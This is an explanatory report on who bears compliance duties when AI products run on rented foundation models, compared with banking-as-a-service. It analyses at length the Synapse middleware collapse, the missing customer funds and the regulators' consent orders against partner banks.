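# Who answers for compliance when AI products are built on rented foundation models

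## What does it mean to build a product on a rented model or a rented bank licence?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains for general use and that other companies build products on. Training one is expensive, and few companies do it. Many more are wrapper companies, which sell chatbots, writing tools or customer-service assistants that run mainly by passing users' requests to another company's foundation model. American consumer finance has a similar arrangement called banking-as-a-service, in which a licensed bank lets non-bank companies offer accounts, cards or payments through it, using apps that look like a bank's.

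In both industries, several companies stand between the person using a product and the company supplying its most important part. If the product does harm, it is often unclear which company should have prevented it, which should have noticed, which has to tell a regulator and which has to pay. American bank regulators already have rules and cases on this question, so banking is a natural place to look for guidance on AI, though it may turn out to be the wrong one.

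One model can serve many products because of how companies train it. Developers usually trained older AI systems on examples of a single job, such as predicting who would repay a loan. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these systems with general-purpose language models, which learn by predicting missing words in text. Such a model can later help with hiring, children's stories or legal drafting, even if its developers don't know about these uses.

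### One message through an AI product

Suppose a clinic buys a chat assistant from a software company and puts it on its website, where a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together. The patient is the end user, and the software company is the wrapper company. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI product with customers, staff or the public. A wrapper company that sells directly to the public is also the deployer.

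Before the patient's question reaches the model, the wrapper company's software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the patient does not see. These might tell the model to discuss only the clinic's services and to direct urgent cases to a doctor. The software may also add earlier parts of the conversation and passages retrieved from the clinic's leaflets. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) treats system prompts and retrieval as separate from the model, because the model's creator intends others to modify them. The separation matters when the answer is wrong, because the fault could lie in the model, in a careless instruction or in a leaflet that the clinic forgot to update.

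The whole bundle then goes through an API, the technical interface that one company's software uses to send requests to another's model or bank systems. The API passes it to the model host, the company that runs the model on its computers and sells access to it. The host may be a cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, or it may be the model provider, the company that trained the model. The model generates a reply, the host returns it through the API, and the wrapper company's software may filter or reformat it. The patient reads the reply on the clinic's page, under the clinic's name, usually with no sign that other companies took part.

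*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software trade group BSA, likens the model to an engine and the finished product to the car around it. BSA uses the comparison to argue that each company's duties should fit its role, because the developer knows how it built the model, while the deployer knows how people use it and hears their complaints. This position suits companies that would rather not answer for one another. Still, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which reports research that Microsoft helped to fund, agrees with BSA on the facts. It concludes that no single company has a complete picture of how the system works, and adds that the companies adapting a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer.

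Real chains can be longer than the clinic's. Several companies may adapt a model in turn. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, also include data suppliers and specialist firms that fine-tune or monitor models for others. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that the parts of a chain affect one another, although the companies behind them may be unable to see each other's work. The names for these roles also vary. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a company that adapts a model, whereas the European Union's AI Act separates model providers, system providers and system deployers (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

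### One deposit through a finance app

Suppose the same patient moves $100 into a finance app. *Banking, Technology, and Instability* (Awrey, 2026) describes what usually happens next. The app's company passes the $100 to a sponsor bank (Awrey calls it a "partner bank"), the licensed bank whose charter and accounts the app uses. The bank could open an account in the patient's name, which would create a direct legal relationship between the bank and the patient. More often, the money goes into a pooled account, a single bank account that holds many end users' money "for the benefit of" them. App companies tend to prefer pooled accounts because they give the companies more flexibility in using the funds.

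When users' money is pooled in one account, the bank's own books may show only the total. A second set of records, the subledger, has to show how much belongs to each person. If three users have $100, $250 and $650, the pooled account should hold $1,000, and somebody must regularly check that it does, a process called reconciliation. If the account holds only $900, the total alone cannot show whose $100 is missing.

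A middleware company often connects the app to the bank, and it often keeps the records too. Many small banks have old computer systems that exchange data in batches, while app developers expect modern APIs, so the middleware company translates between them. Once it has connected one app to a bank, it can reuse much of the work for the next. The best-known middleware company, Synapse, went bankrupt in 2024 and left thousands of people unable to access their money.

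The end user may not know about these arrangements. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, insures deposits up to $250,000 per depositor, per account type, per bank, and finance apps often mention this. The insurance covers the failure of the bank, not the failure of the company behind the app. Kitchura (2024), writing from within the Federal Reserve, warns in *Complex Bank–Fintech Partnerships* that customers may not understand this. The Atlanta Fed's *Fintechs chains of relationships and interlocking accountability* (2024) quotes Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the agency that charters national banks, who shared this concern and said such chains can leave "the public unwittingly expecting banks and bank regulators to cover problems" wherever they arise.

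### The two chains side by side

| | AI product | Finance app |
|---|---|---|
| Customer relationship | Wrapper company, or a deployer that buys from it | The app's company |
| Records | Wrapper company or deployer keeps user accounts and conversations; host or provider may log requests | App or middleware company keeps individual balances; sponsor bank keeps the pooled total |
| Licence | Generally none for the model | Sponsor bank's charter |
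| Power to cut off service | Model provider or host, by closing API access | Sponsor bank, by ending the arrangement; middleware company, if the connection runs through it |

Licensing is the clearest difference between the two. American law allows only chartered banks and other depository institutions to take deposits, and it restricts access to the central bank accounts through which payments settle. A company that wants to offer accounts must therefore get a charter or work with an institution that has one. Offering a foundation model generally requires no licence in the United States or the European Union, though European law does impose duties on providers. The clinic in the example may need a licence to practise medicine, but neither the wrapper company nor the model provider needs a licence to supply a language model.

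A finance app that loses its sponsor bank cannot lawfully carry on as before until another bank takes it. A wrapper company that loses its model provider has a technical and commercial problem, possibly a severe one, but the law does not prevent it from sending its requests to a competitor or running a model that anyone can download. Hopkins and colleagues caution that switching can be costly, because developers shape their applications around the quirks of a particular model.

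The two chains are also similar in who deals with the customer. Banks have bought outside technology for decades, from core software to cloud computing, but the bank traditionally chose the suppliers and dealt with the customer. Awrey describes banking-as-a-service as inverting this arrangement, because the technology company deals with the customer and buys banking services from a bank in the background. The typical wrapper company likewise owns the brand and the customer relationship, and buys the function that the customer came for.

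### Why companies rent

Awrey starts from the old economic question of whether a company should make something or buy it. Buying tends to be better when contracts are cheap to write and enforce, when the supplier has skills or scale that the buyer lacks, and when technology changes so fast that the buyer would rather have someone else pay to keep up. All three conditions apply to foundation models. Hopkins and colleagues describe the money, data and expertise needed to train one as prohibitive for many firms. Renting is also quick. A wrapper company can move to a newer model by redirecting its requests, while a company with its own model would have to pay for training again.

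Finance apps have these reasons and one more, which Awrey calls regulatory arbitrage. They can offer much of what a bank offers without bearing the full cost of being one. In a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey that Awrey cites, compliance made up 8.7 percent of non-interest expenses at banks with under $100 million in assets. The bank, in turn, gets fees and cheap deposits. At The Bancorp, one of the two banks behind the banking app Chime, partnerships with finance apps bring in nearly all deposits, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Rewrite Their BaaS Strategies Around Deposits and Fees*.

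A wrapper company has no comparable licence to avoid, so this motive is largely missing from AI, though a weaker form of it may be present. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software suppliers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, who may have little practical control over those risks.

Estimates of how common licence renting is vary with the definition. Awrey puts the number of American sponsor banks in the hundreds, each typically serving dozens of apps. An S&P estimate from January 2024 counted fewer than 100 community banks acting as sponsors, while the US Treasury, which defined partnership much more broadly, found that two thirds of all insured institutions had entered one between 2018 and 2021. Wrapper companies are harder to count because no regulator charters them. Hopkins and colleagues call AI supply chains common and say that a handful of well-resourced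 organisations dominate the most advanced models, which implies that a great many products depend on few suppliers.

### Four duties

"Answering for compliance" can mean at least four things, and a chain can divide them among different companies.

To prevent harm, the model provider can train its model not to guess about medicines, the wrapper company can write stricter instructions, and the clinic can limit its assistant to appointments. Monitoring means watching a product in use to notice harm or misuse, by reviewing conversations or reconciling a pooled account. Reporting means telling a public authority what has happened, as banks must when they suspect money laundering. Paying means compensating the person harmed or bearing the penalty.

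Other writers use different categories. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish prevention from three responses to harm: recourse stops it, repair corrects it, and reparation compensates for it. Reed and colleagues find four stages in the regulatory systems they studied: identifying risks, putting safeguards in place, monitoring for failure, and correcting it. Both schemes are useful, but neither treats reporting as a separate category. Banking needs one because the regulator's power to intervene depends heavily on what the bank tells it.

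Kitchura explains that a bank and an app's company may divide work between them by contract, but the bank remains responsible for complying with the law. If the app's company checks customers' identities badly, the bank still has to answer to its regulator. The bank can only monitor this work and report on it if it has access to the data, and Kitchura lists the difficulties that arise when it doesn't, from customers' account records to money-laundering controls.

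The company that pays for a harm may likewise not be the one best able to prevent it. In *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, Hsu (2024) discussed the case of Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ruled for Moffatt. Hsu thought the result obvious but the position behind it unsatisfactory, because "accountability at its best aligns responsibility with capability." By his account, Air Canada alone was responsible, even though another company ran the chatbot's underlying language model and was far better able to fix it.

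### Whether banking is the right comparison

Hsu's speech comes close to comparing AI suppliers with sponsor banks, but he based his proposal on "shared responsibility" in cloud computing, where cloud companies and their customers split security and maintenance according to the service bought. He imagined a similar split for AI across infrastructure, model and application, and doubted that contracts and lawsuits alone would produce it. He complained in a different speech, six weeks later, that the public expects banks to cover problems anywhere in a chain.

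Other writers use different comparisons. Reed and colleagues cite work that likens the AI chain to manufacturing, where one firm's components go into another's finished goods. BSA prefers a comparison with privacy law, which separates the company that decides how and why to use personal data from the one that only handles it on instructions. A model provider would have light duties if it were treated as following instructions, but might have to answer for a defective part if it were treated as a parts manufacturer.

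Treating a model provider like a sponsor bank would give it more responsibility. A sponsor bank supplies a service behind the customer-facing app and must still answer to its regulator for compliance, whatever its contracts provide. The argument for giving a model provider the same role needs testing, because the bank holds the money and a licence that it can lose. A model provider can cut off a wrapper company, but it may know much less about what the product does, and it generally has no licence through which a regulator could discipline it.

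## How did Synapse lose track of its customers' money?

Sankaet Pathak founded Synapse in 2014 (Fortune, 2025). The company sold software that let finance apps offer accounts, cards and payments through licensed banks, and about 100 apps came to use it. In May 2024, less than three weeks after Synapse filed for bankruptcy, tens of thousands of those apps' customers lost access to their money. When the banks compared their cash with Synapse's records, the cash was tens of millions of dollars short.

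Much of the public record comes from Jelena McWilliams, the trustee who took charge of the bankrupt company on 24 May 2024. She reported regularly to the court, beginning with her *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report* (2024). She had no staff at Synapse and no money, so she took most of her figures from the banks, each of which had an interest in who would bear the loss.

### Why Synapse kept the ledger

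The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer finance law, sued Synapse in August 2025. According to its *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), when a customer tapped a button to send $50, the app passed the request to Synapse, which passed it to a bank. Because every instruction went through Synapse, Synapse could record which customer each payment belonged to, and the bank relied on it to do so.

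Synapse's main partner was Evolve Bank & Trust, a regional bank in Arkansas. Evolve received a ledger report from Synapse every day and could look up customers' balances on Synapse's online dashboard. Some apps also kept their own records and compared them with Synapse's. For others, Synapse kept the only records, as two other partner banks, AMG National Trust and Lineage Bank, explained in a joint statement attached to McWilliams's *Chapter 11 Twelfth Status Report* (2024).

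Synapse was a natural choice to keep the subledger because it handled every instruction. The arrangement was weak because the banks had no complete record of their own to check the subledger against. They later told McWilliams that they had not known which customers' money made up any given pooled account.

### How the money spread over several banks

Until the summer of 2023, a customer who opened an account through one of these apps typically got a deposit agreement with Evolve. Synapse then began moving apps to a "cash management" programme at its subsidiary Synapse Brokerage, a registered securities broker. The main selling point was deposit insurance. The limit applies to each bank separately, so spreading a large balance over several banks insures more of it. The deposits also earned interest, which Synapse shared with the apps and their customers, according to McWilliams's *Chapter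 11 Trustee's Third Status Report* (2024).

Over several months, Synapse Brokerage moved about $650 million from Evolve to AMG and other banks, but Evolve still handled some transactions. If a customer was paid by direct deposit, her wages still arrived at Evolve, because her employer had Evolve's routing number on file. Synapse then swept the money into a pooled account at AMG in the name of Synapse Brokerage. Evolve processed the customer's debit card payments, but when she sent money to an account elsewhere, Lineage made the transfer on Synapse's instructions. In late 2023, some of the money also went to American Deposit Management Company (ADMC), which places deposits with a network of other banks.

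One person's money could come in through one bank, sit at another and go out through a third. McWilliams wrote that this made it "both essential and difficult to reconcile transactions". AMG held pooled money but had no official relationship with any app or customer. Evolve and Lineage processed payments, and both later argued that they were not responsible for the brokerage customers' deposits. Only Synapse had records covering the whole system, and it kept them in a single database that mixed its own accounts with those of its brokerage arm.

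AMG and Lineage wrote that Synapse also often directed large transfers between banks for reasons unrelated to any particular customer's transactions, reportedly to earn more interest or obtain more insurance cover. AMG received more than $80 million from ADMC in this way as Synapse was closing down. After such a transfer, Synapse had to change its ledger to show that a group of customers now had their money at AMG, although those customers had done nothing. AMG and Lineage concluded that nobody could calculate how much of a given customer's balance was at each bank.

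Oversight was similarly divided among regulators. The Federal Reserve supervised Evolve, the FDIC supervised Lineage, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised AMG and the fourth partner, American Bank. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the brokerage industry's own regulator oversaw Synapse Brokerage. No banking agency directly regulated Synapse itself.

The CFPB alleges that by September 2023, if not earlier, both Synapse and Evolve knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars too little. Synapse began moving customers' money out of Evolve into the brokerage programme only in October. If the CFPB is right, at least part of the shortage already existed when most of the money was still at one bank, so the programme did not cause all of it, and spreading the money mainly made the shortage harder to trace.

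Several companies in the chain had reason to worry well before customers heard anything. Synapse's audit committee hired the investigations firm Kroll in 2023 to audit and reconcile the ledgers. Lineage says it discovered that autumn that Synapse had put about $60 million of customers' money into a reserve account meant to secure Synapse's own obligations to the bank. Lineage moved the money to a pooled account for customers and ended its contract with Synapse in March 2024.

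### From bankruptcy to freeze

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and asked the court to let it sell all its assets to TabaPay for $9.7 million. TabaPay insisted that Synapse and Evolve first settle their dispute and make sure the accounts at Evolve were fully funded. They disagreed about a payment that Evolve was supposed to make towards the settlement, and by 9 May the sale had fallen through.

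On 11 May Evolve lost access to Synapse's dashboard, and Synapse stopped sending the daily ledger reports. Evolve stopped processing transactions the same day and froze the customers' accounts. Lineage froze its accounts too. People could not use their cards, withdraw savings or receive their wages. Evolve told the court that the loss of access had forced it to act. A bank that cannot tell whose balance is whose has good reason to stop paying out of a pooled account, but the freeze also shows how far Evolve depended on a supplier it had been in dispute with for months.

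On 17 May Synapse sent each bank a "trial balance", a list of customers and the amounts that, according to Synapse, the bank held for them. A week later, on the day the court approved McWilliams's appointment, Synapse dismissed its entire staff for lack of funds.

McWilliams had to find out who was owed what without help from the people who understood the ledger. A forensic accounting firm quoted a fee that the bankrupt company could not afford. Amazon Web Services and the database company MongoDB agreed to keep the records online although Synapse was behind on its bills. McWilliams had heard that only two former engineers knew the master credentials for the Amazon system, but both told her they had no access.

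McWilliams therefore accepted a proposal from some of the banks to reconcile their records with one another. In June 2024, their open questions about the ledger included why some apps had negative balances, why Synapse had assigned large negative balances to some banks and none to others, and whether Synapse had changed the assignment of apps' money to banks between 8 and 17 May, as its ledger suggested.

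The banks then worked separately. AMG checked Synapse's list against the apps' own records and began paying in May. Lineage hired a former Synapse engineer to help it read the ledger. Evolve hired a consultancy, Ankura, which worked through more than 100 million transaction records from Synapse, Evolve and the Federal Reserve, according to Evolve's statement in McWilliams's *Chapter 11 Trustee's Eleventh Status Report* (2024). Ankura finished in October 2024, five months after the freeze. No one ever fully reconciled the records across all the banks, and by April 2025 McWilliams had wound down her own part of the work, citing its cost and complexity and the lack of money, according to her *Chapter 11 Trustee's Sixteenth Status Report* (2025).

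### Whose money is missing from a pooled account?

A small example shows why the problem was so hard. Three apps, A, B and C, share one pooled account. Their ledgers show 40 owed to A's customers, 35 to B's and 25 to C's, but the account holds only 80 of the 100 owed.

One of A's customers may have withdrawn the missing 20 without the ledger recording it, in which case A's customers are owed only 20 and nobody has lost anything. Someone may have used the 20 to pay a company's bills. Or 20 belonging to B's customers may have gone to another bank and still be there. In each case the totals are the same, 100 on the ledgers and 80 in the account, and nothing about the remaining dollars shows whose they are. The only way to find out what happened is to trace individual transactions until one fails to match.

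Meanwhile people want their money, and somebody has to decide how to divide the 80.

| | A's customers | B's customers | C's customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owed according to the ledgers | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| Everyone shares the loss | 32 | 28 | 20 | 80 |
| A's customers bear it all | 20 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| B's customers bear it all | 40 | 15 | 25 | 80 |
| C's customers bear it all | 40 | 35 | 5 | 80 |

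If everyone shares the loss, each customer gets 80 cents on the dollar. This is quick and requires no finding about the cause, but if A's programme created the gap, customers of B and C pay for A's failure. Charging the loss to one app avoids this only if someone can prove where the loss arose. If it were wrongly charged to C, C's customers would get 20 cents on the dollar.

In June 2024, McWilliams gave the court four options. The banks could pay customers in full where the records matched and pay the others nothing for now. They could pay the matched accounts in full and divide the shortage among the rest. They could divide the shortage among everybody, or pay nobody until the reconciliation was complete. She recommended paying the matched accounts promptly, but warned that some people would probably get more or less than a full reconciliation would give them.

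When several banks hold the money, the ledger's assignment of customers to banks can determine who bears the loss. Suppose two banks hold 40 each, and the ledger assigns A's customers to the first bank and B's and C's to the second. The first bank can pay A's customers in full, but the second has only 40 for customers who are owed 60. If the ledger had assigned B's customers to the first bank instead of A's, B's customers would have been paid in full and A's would have shared the loss with C's.

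Something like this may have happened to customers of the app Yotta. In a statement attached to McWilliams's third report, Evolve described a Synapse ledger dated 11 April 2024 that listed $109 million for Yotta's customers at AMG, American Bank and the banks in ADMC's network. The ledger for 17 May listed only $1.4 million, all of it at AMG. Evolve said that those institutions had sent no money to it or to Yotta's customers between those dates. Either the money went somewhere else, or Synapse reassigned it in the ledger without a matching transfer. Evolve called for an investigation to determine which.

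### How large was the gap?

Several figures are in circulation, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Amount | Date | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $265 million | 6 June 2024 | Still owed to customers according to the ledgers, after early payments | McWilliams |
| $180 million | 6 June 2024 | Cash at the four banks | McWilliams |
| $85 million | 6 June 2024 | The difference between the two amounts above | McWilliams |
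| $65–96 million | 20 June 2024 | The gap after further reconciliation | McWilliams |
| $60–90 million | August 2025 | The gap as the CFPB stated it | CFPB |

The single figure of $85 million became a range of $65 million to $96 million because some of the banks held about $31 million from interest and rebate payments, and nobody had established how much of it belonged to customers. McWilliams's later reports give the range as $65 million to $95 million. The CFPB attributes its slightly lower range to McWilliams without explaining the difference, which may be only rounding.

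McWilliams's later reports also mention $219 million, the pooled money that the banks held for customers when she was appointed. This is higher than the $180 million mainly because it includes about $55 million that AMG paid out just before her appointment. The $46 million reported in news coverage from late 2025 is the amount the CFPB set aside for Synapse's victims, not an estimate of the gap. Evolve coincidentally held almost the same amount, $46.9 million, in pooled money at the time of the freeze.

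### Rival accounts of the cause

Evolve blames Synapse's record-keeping. It says that Synapse was contractually required to keep an accurate ledger and didn't, and that Ankura found the ledger conflicted with Synapse's own transaction data and with records from Evolve and the Federal Reserve. Evolve says it only processed payments for the brokerage customers and has returned or is returning the money it held. The trade publication Banking Dive reported that, according to Evolve, the rest of the customers' money was at the other partner banks.

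Pathak blames Evolve. Fortune reports that he has made allegations against the bank in court documents and in an interview. According to Evolve, Pathak claims that the bank still has the remaining money. Evolve denies this, adding that it "would conveniently solve the problem of his inaccurate ledgers."

Yotta goes further and accuses Evolve of theft. It alleges that Evolve ran a Ponzi or Ponzi-like scheme, in which money from some customers covers what is owed to others, and gave Yotta false balance information to hide it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Evolve Bank Dodges Yotta Suit Over Synapse-Linked Funds Misuse* (2026), Yotta claims that Evolve mixed together more than $75 million of customers' money after bungling a transfer for customers of another finance company.

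AMG and Lineage, which have a different complaint, said they had paid out nearly everything they held and that no customer had reported a wrong payment to them. They also noticed that many Yotta customers had posted Evolve's results online, and that the total balances Ankura had reconstructed for these people matched their own records and figures Pathak had published. If that is generally true, Synapse's ledger was roughly right about how much each person should have had, and the failure was in not knowing where the money was or whether it was there at all. AMG and Lineage added up their own transfers and found they had sent Evolve $958 million more than they had received from it. This does not show that Evolve kept the money, because Evolve also paid for customers' card purchases.

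The evidence does not establish what caused the shortfall. Evolve paid for Ankura's work while defending itself in court. Citing the litigation, it declined to give McWilliams most of the details, and she did not endorse the conclusions. Ankura had no transaction-level data from the other banks, so it could not say where any money outside Evolve was. Pathak and Yotta also had a great deal at stake, and no court had ruled on the truth of their allegations by the spring of 2026. McWilliams concluded in April 2025 that a shortage at some of the banks appeared to have existed before the bankruptcy. That makes it unlikely that the confusion of May 2024 caused the whole gap, but the earlier cause could have been bad bookkeeping, misuse of money or both.

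### Why deposit insurance did not pay

Deposit insurance applies only when a bank fails, and none of Synapse's partner banks did. Over the following months, they paid out most of the cash they held.

Synapse had marketed its brokerage programme as a way to get more deposit insurance. Spreading a customer's money over several banks protects her better if one of them fails. But at Synapse it also meant more transfers and more sets of records to match, which increased the risk of the kind of loss that the insurance does not cover.

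Even if a bank had failed, the FDIC would still have needed to know how much of the pooled account belonged to each person, and that information was missing. In 2024 the agency proposed a recordkeeping rule for such accounts.

### What customers got back

Recovery depended heavily on which app a customer had used and which bank Synapse had assigned them to. By 12 November 2024, AMG had paid in full the balances it held for more than 85,000 customers of 12 apps. Lineage had paid more than $55 million to about 10,000 people, and Evolve was paying out about $21 million. Together, the banks had paid or were about to pay $187 million of the $219 million in pooled money, or 85 percent. That percentage is a share of the cash the banks held, so it leaves out the shortfall between that cash and what customers were owed.

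Evolve emailed about 118,000 people that month with a link to their reconstructed balance across all the banks and the amount Evolve would pay. AMG and Lineage cited a customer who had expected $282,100. Evolve reconstructed the same balance, but its payment was $579.

Money in the older type of account, where customers had a direct deposit agreement with a bank, fared much better. The banks held about $6.5 million of it at the time of the freeze, and McWilliams knew of no reported shortage. This is weak evidence in favour of the simpler arrangement, because little money was left in it by then and the CFPB dates the original deficit to a time when the arrangement was still widely used.

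Some customers who eventually got their money back went without it for more than eight months. The CFPB reported that customers could not pay for food, rent or medical care, and that some lost all or most of their life savings. According to Banking Dive, a website run by and for Yotta customers listed $40.3 million still owed to 4,803 people, an average of about $8,400 each. Yotta puts its customers' losses at $80 million in its lawsuit. Neither figure comes from an independent audit.

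The CFPB brought its case against Synapse on 21 August 2025. It argued that Synapse had committed an unfair practice by failing to keep adequate records of where customers' money was and to make sure that those records matched the banks'. It did not try to prove where the money had gone. Under the law that the CFPB enforces, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. Customers could not control how Synapse moved their money or know that the balance on their screens did not match the banks' records.

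Synapse agreed to a judgment, entered on 12 September 2025, that bars the sale of customer information and imposes a one-dollar penalty, according to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* case page. The penalty is so small because Synapse had nothing to pay with, and because any penalty lets the CFPB compensate victims from its civil penalty fund, which holds penalties collected in other cases. The CFPB approved an allocation from the fund on 28 November 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFPB Allocates $46M to Victims of Synapse Fintech Collapse*.

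American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* puts the exact sum at $46,248,291 and says it was unclear how the CFPB would divide it or whether everyone would be repaid in full. The money would cover about 50 to 70 percent of the gap, based on McWilliams's estimates. Banking Dive reported in the spring of 2026 that customers were still waiting for it. If it reaches them, Synapse will have paid $1, and companies that broke the law in unrelated cases will have paid for a large part of the loss.

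### Yotta's suit against Evolve

With Synapse insolvent, the banks were the obvious companies to sue. Customers filed a proposed class action against Evolve and Lineage in Tennessee in April 2025 (Price, 2025, *Fintech Customers Sue Banks Over Synapse Collapse*). Yotta had already sued Evolve in a California federal court in September 2024. Judge Trina Thompson dismissed that suit in May 2025 because Yotta had not explained in enough detail who had mismanaged the money, when, and how, Banking Dive reported. Yotta filed a more detailed version, accusing Evolve of misappropriating millions of dollars and lying to cover it up.

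In February 2026, nearly two years after the freeze, Thompson dismissed this version as well, ruling that Synapse should have been a defendant. *Evolve Bank Freed From Fintech Yotta's Fraud Suit, For Now* (Ruscoe, 2026) reports that Yotta could not continue in federal court without Synapse but could file again in a state court. The ruling did not clear Evolve of the allegations, but it left Yotta's federal claim against the bank dependent on a company with no staff and no money.

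Yotta sued again in a California state court on 13 March 2026 and also appealed the federal ruling, Banking Dive reported. This time it named Synapse as a defendant "out of an abundance of caution", but said it did not intend to bring any claims against the company.

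## Whom did bank regulators hold responsible, and did it work?

Regulators held the sponsor banks responsible. In 2023 and 2024 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued orders against at least six banks that worked with finance apps or similar companies, including Evolve and Lineage, two of Synapse's four partner banks. The orders told these banks to vet and monitor their partners more closely, and Lineage largely stopped partnering with such companies. But most of the orders either came before Synapse failed or grew out of examinations that predated the failure. The Evolve and Lineage orders did not require either bank to repay customers. In 2026 regulators began loosening the rules behind those two orders.

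### A bank keeps its duties when it outsources the work

An American bank must operate safely and obey the law, including consumer protection law and the laws against financial crime, whether its own staff or another company does the work. The standard statement of this rule is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), issued by the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies wrote that a bank's "use of third parties does not diminish its responsibility to meet these requirements". The guidance appeared eleven months before Synapse's customers lost access to their money.

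The guidance also describes how a bank should manage the risks of using outside companies, a task bankers call third-party risk management. It covers each stage of the relationship, from planning, vetting and contract negotiation to monitoring and termination. At the planning stage, for instance, a bank should already consider how it would move the work to another company or take it over itself.

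The agencies expected banks to oversee outside companies most closely when those companies supported "critical activities", meaning activities that could expose the bank to significant risk if the company failed, or significantly affect customers or the bank's finances or operations. Each bank decided for itself which activities were critical, but keeping the only record of who owned the money in a pooled account seems clearly to meet the definition.

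The guidance is not law, and the agencies said it imposed no new requirements. Their power to order a bank to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices or breaches of law comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. In a consent order, the bank accepts the terms without a hearing, usually without admitting or denying the charges. Guidance can still influence what examiners criticise. Two FDIC orders from early 2024 did not cite the 2023 guidance, but Consumer Finance Monitor suspected in *Recent FDIC consent orders show increased regulation scrutiny of bank relationships* (2024) that examiners had relied on it.

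Banks, technology companies and others sent the agencies 82 letters about the draft. Some commenters thought it too prescriptive, while others wanted minimum standards or more detail about what examiners expected. The agencies kept to general principles, which suited banks of very different sizes but left each one to work out how much checking was enough.

### Why regulators went through the banks

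Banking agencies get most of their power from a bank's charter. They can examine a bank, limit its growth, stop its dividends and, in the worst case, close it. Regulators could stop a bank from working with Synapse, but Synapse had no charter for them to revoke.

The Bank Service Company Act gives the banking agencies some authority over companies that perform services for banks, including middleware companies. Several commenters on the 2023 guidance wanted the agencies to use this authority on "systemically important" suppliers. Others wanted banks to automatically receive the agencies' examination reports on the suppliers they used. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC replied that they would not revise the guidance to cover particular kinds of relationship, and that they could not use guidance to grant requests that required a change in the law.

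Supervising a chain through its banks makes it clear who must answer to the regulator, but the regulator may see little more than the bank does. Evolve relied on reports that Synapse prepared. Three federal agencies shared supervision of the four partner banks, so an examiner at any one bank saw only part of the system.

### What the orders required of Evolve and Lineage

The Federal Reserve and Arkansas's banking department put their order against Evolve into effect on 11 June 2024, a month after Evolve froze its customers' accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* deals mainly with Evolve's Open Banking Division, the unit that served finance apps. The FDIC's *Consent Order* (2024) against Lineage is dated 30 January 2024, almost three months before Synapse filed for bankruptcy. Both orders mostly required the bank to write plans, often within 60 or 90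 days, for its regulator to review.

Lineage's order is the more detailed on vetting. Before taking on a partner, the bank had to assess the company's finances, contracts, licences and expected volume of business, and what it told customers about deposit insurance. The bank also had to identify any other companies involved in the transactions. The FDIC applied its requirements to companies that dealt with Lineage directly and to companies that dealt with those partners, if their money or transactions passed through the bank. Lineage was therefore also responsible for an app that reached it only through a middleware company, even if the bank and the app's developer had never signed a contract.

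Evolve had to adopt a common method for rating the risk of each partner and product, and set standards for taking on, monitoring and dropping partners. Its board, or a board committee, had to approve each new partner in writing.

Lineage's board had to receive monthly reports on its partners' activity, including in pooled accounts. An independent firm had to assess every existing partner's finances, key staff changes, customer complaints and suspicious transactions, and the bank had to repeat the assessment each year. At Evolve, the Federal Reserve paid particular attention to complaints, and wanted the bank's partners to investigate them, look for common causes and report to the bank regularly. Those reports matter because customers usually complain to the app, so the bank may otherwise never hear of the problem.

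The Evolve order contains the clause most relevant to Synapse's failure. It required Evolve to make sure that ledger and subledger responsibilities were "clearly defined, established, and maintained", including during a "material business disruption". It did not require Evolve to keep its own copy of the subledger or to reconcile it daily. By Evolve's account, its contract already required Synapse to keep an accurate ledger, so defining the responsibility clearly would not have been enough. How much more the clause requires depends largely on how strictly supervisors interpret "maintained". Lineage's order has no equivalent clause, although it required the bank's annual outside audit to consider whether the record-keeping for its partner business was appropriate.

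Both orders are much more detailed on money laundering. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. Evolve had to hire an outside consultant to review its whole anti-money-laundering programme, starting with a list of all its partners and products, so that the bank could rate the risk of each and make sure the programme covered it. It also had to fill gaps in its information about existing customers. A second review would test whether its monitoring software captured the right data and used sensible alert thresholds.

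The Federal Reserve also required outside reviewers to check wire transfers connected with Evolve's partners from April to September 2023 for suspicious activity that the bank had failed to report. If the results were bad, supervisors could extend the review to other periods. Lineage had to arrange a similar review of all activity in its largest partner account from September 2022 to the date of the order. It also had to appoint a qualified officer for this work who reported directly to the board.

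The two regulators restricted new business in different ways. Evolve needed written approval from its supervisors to take on a new partner or offer a new product to an existing one. Each request had to include the proposed contract and explain how the bank would manage the risk. Lineage could take on new partners once it had written a formal vetting process, submitted it to the FDIC for comment and put it into effect. Even then, it could not take deposits through new partners until it had a proper programme for managing them and effective controls against money laundering. Neither order required the bank to drop its existing partners.

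Under the order, Lineage had 60 days to write a general plan for an orderly separation from its significant partners. If either side decided to end a contract, the bank had 30 days to produce a specific plan. Lineage ended its contract with Synapse in March 2024, while the order was in force, but still had to freeze accounts in May. A bank's exit plan may be of little use to customers if the middleware company keeps the records and then shuts down.

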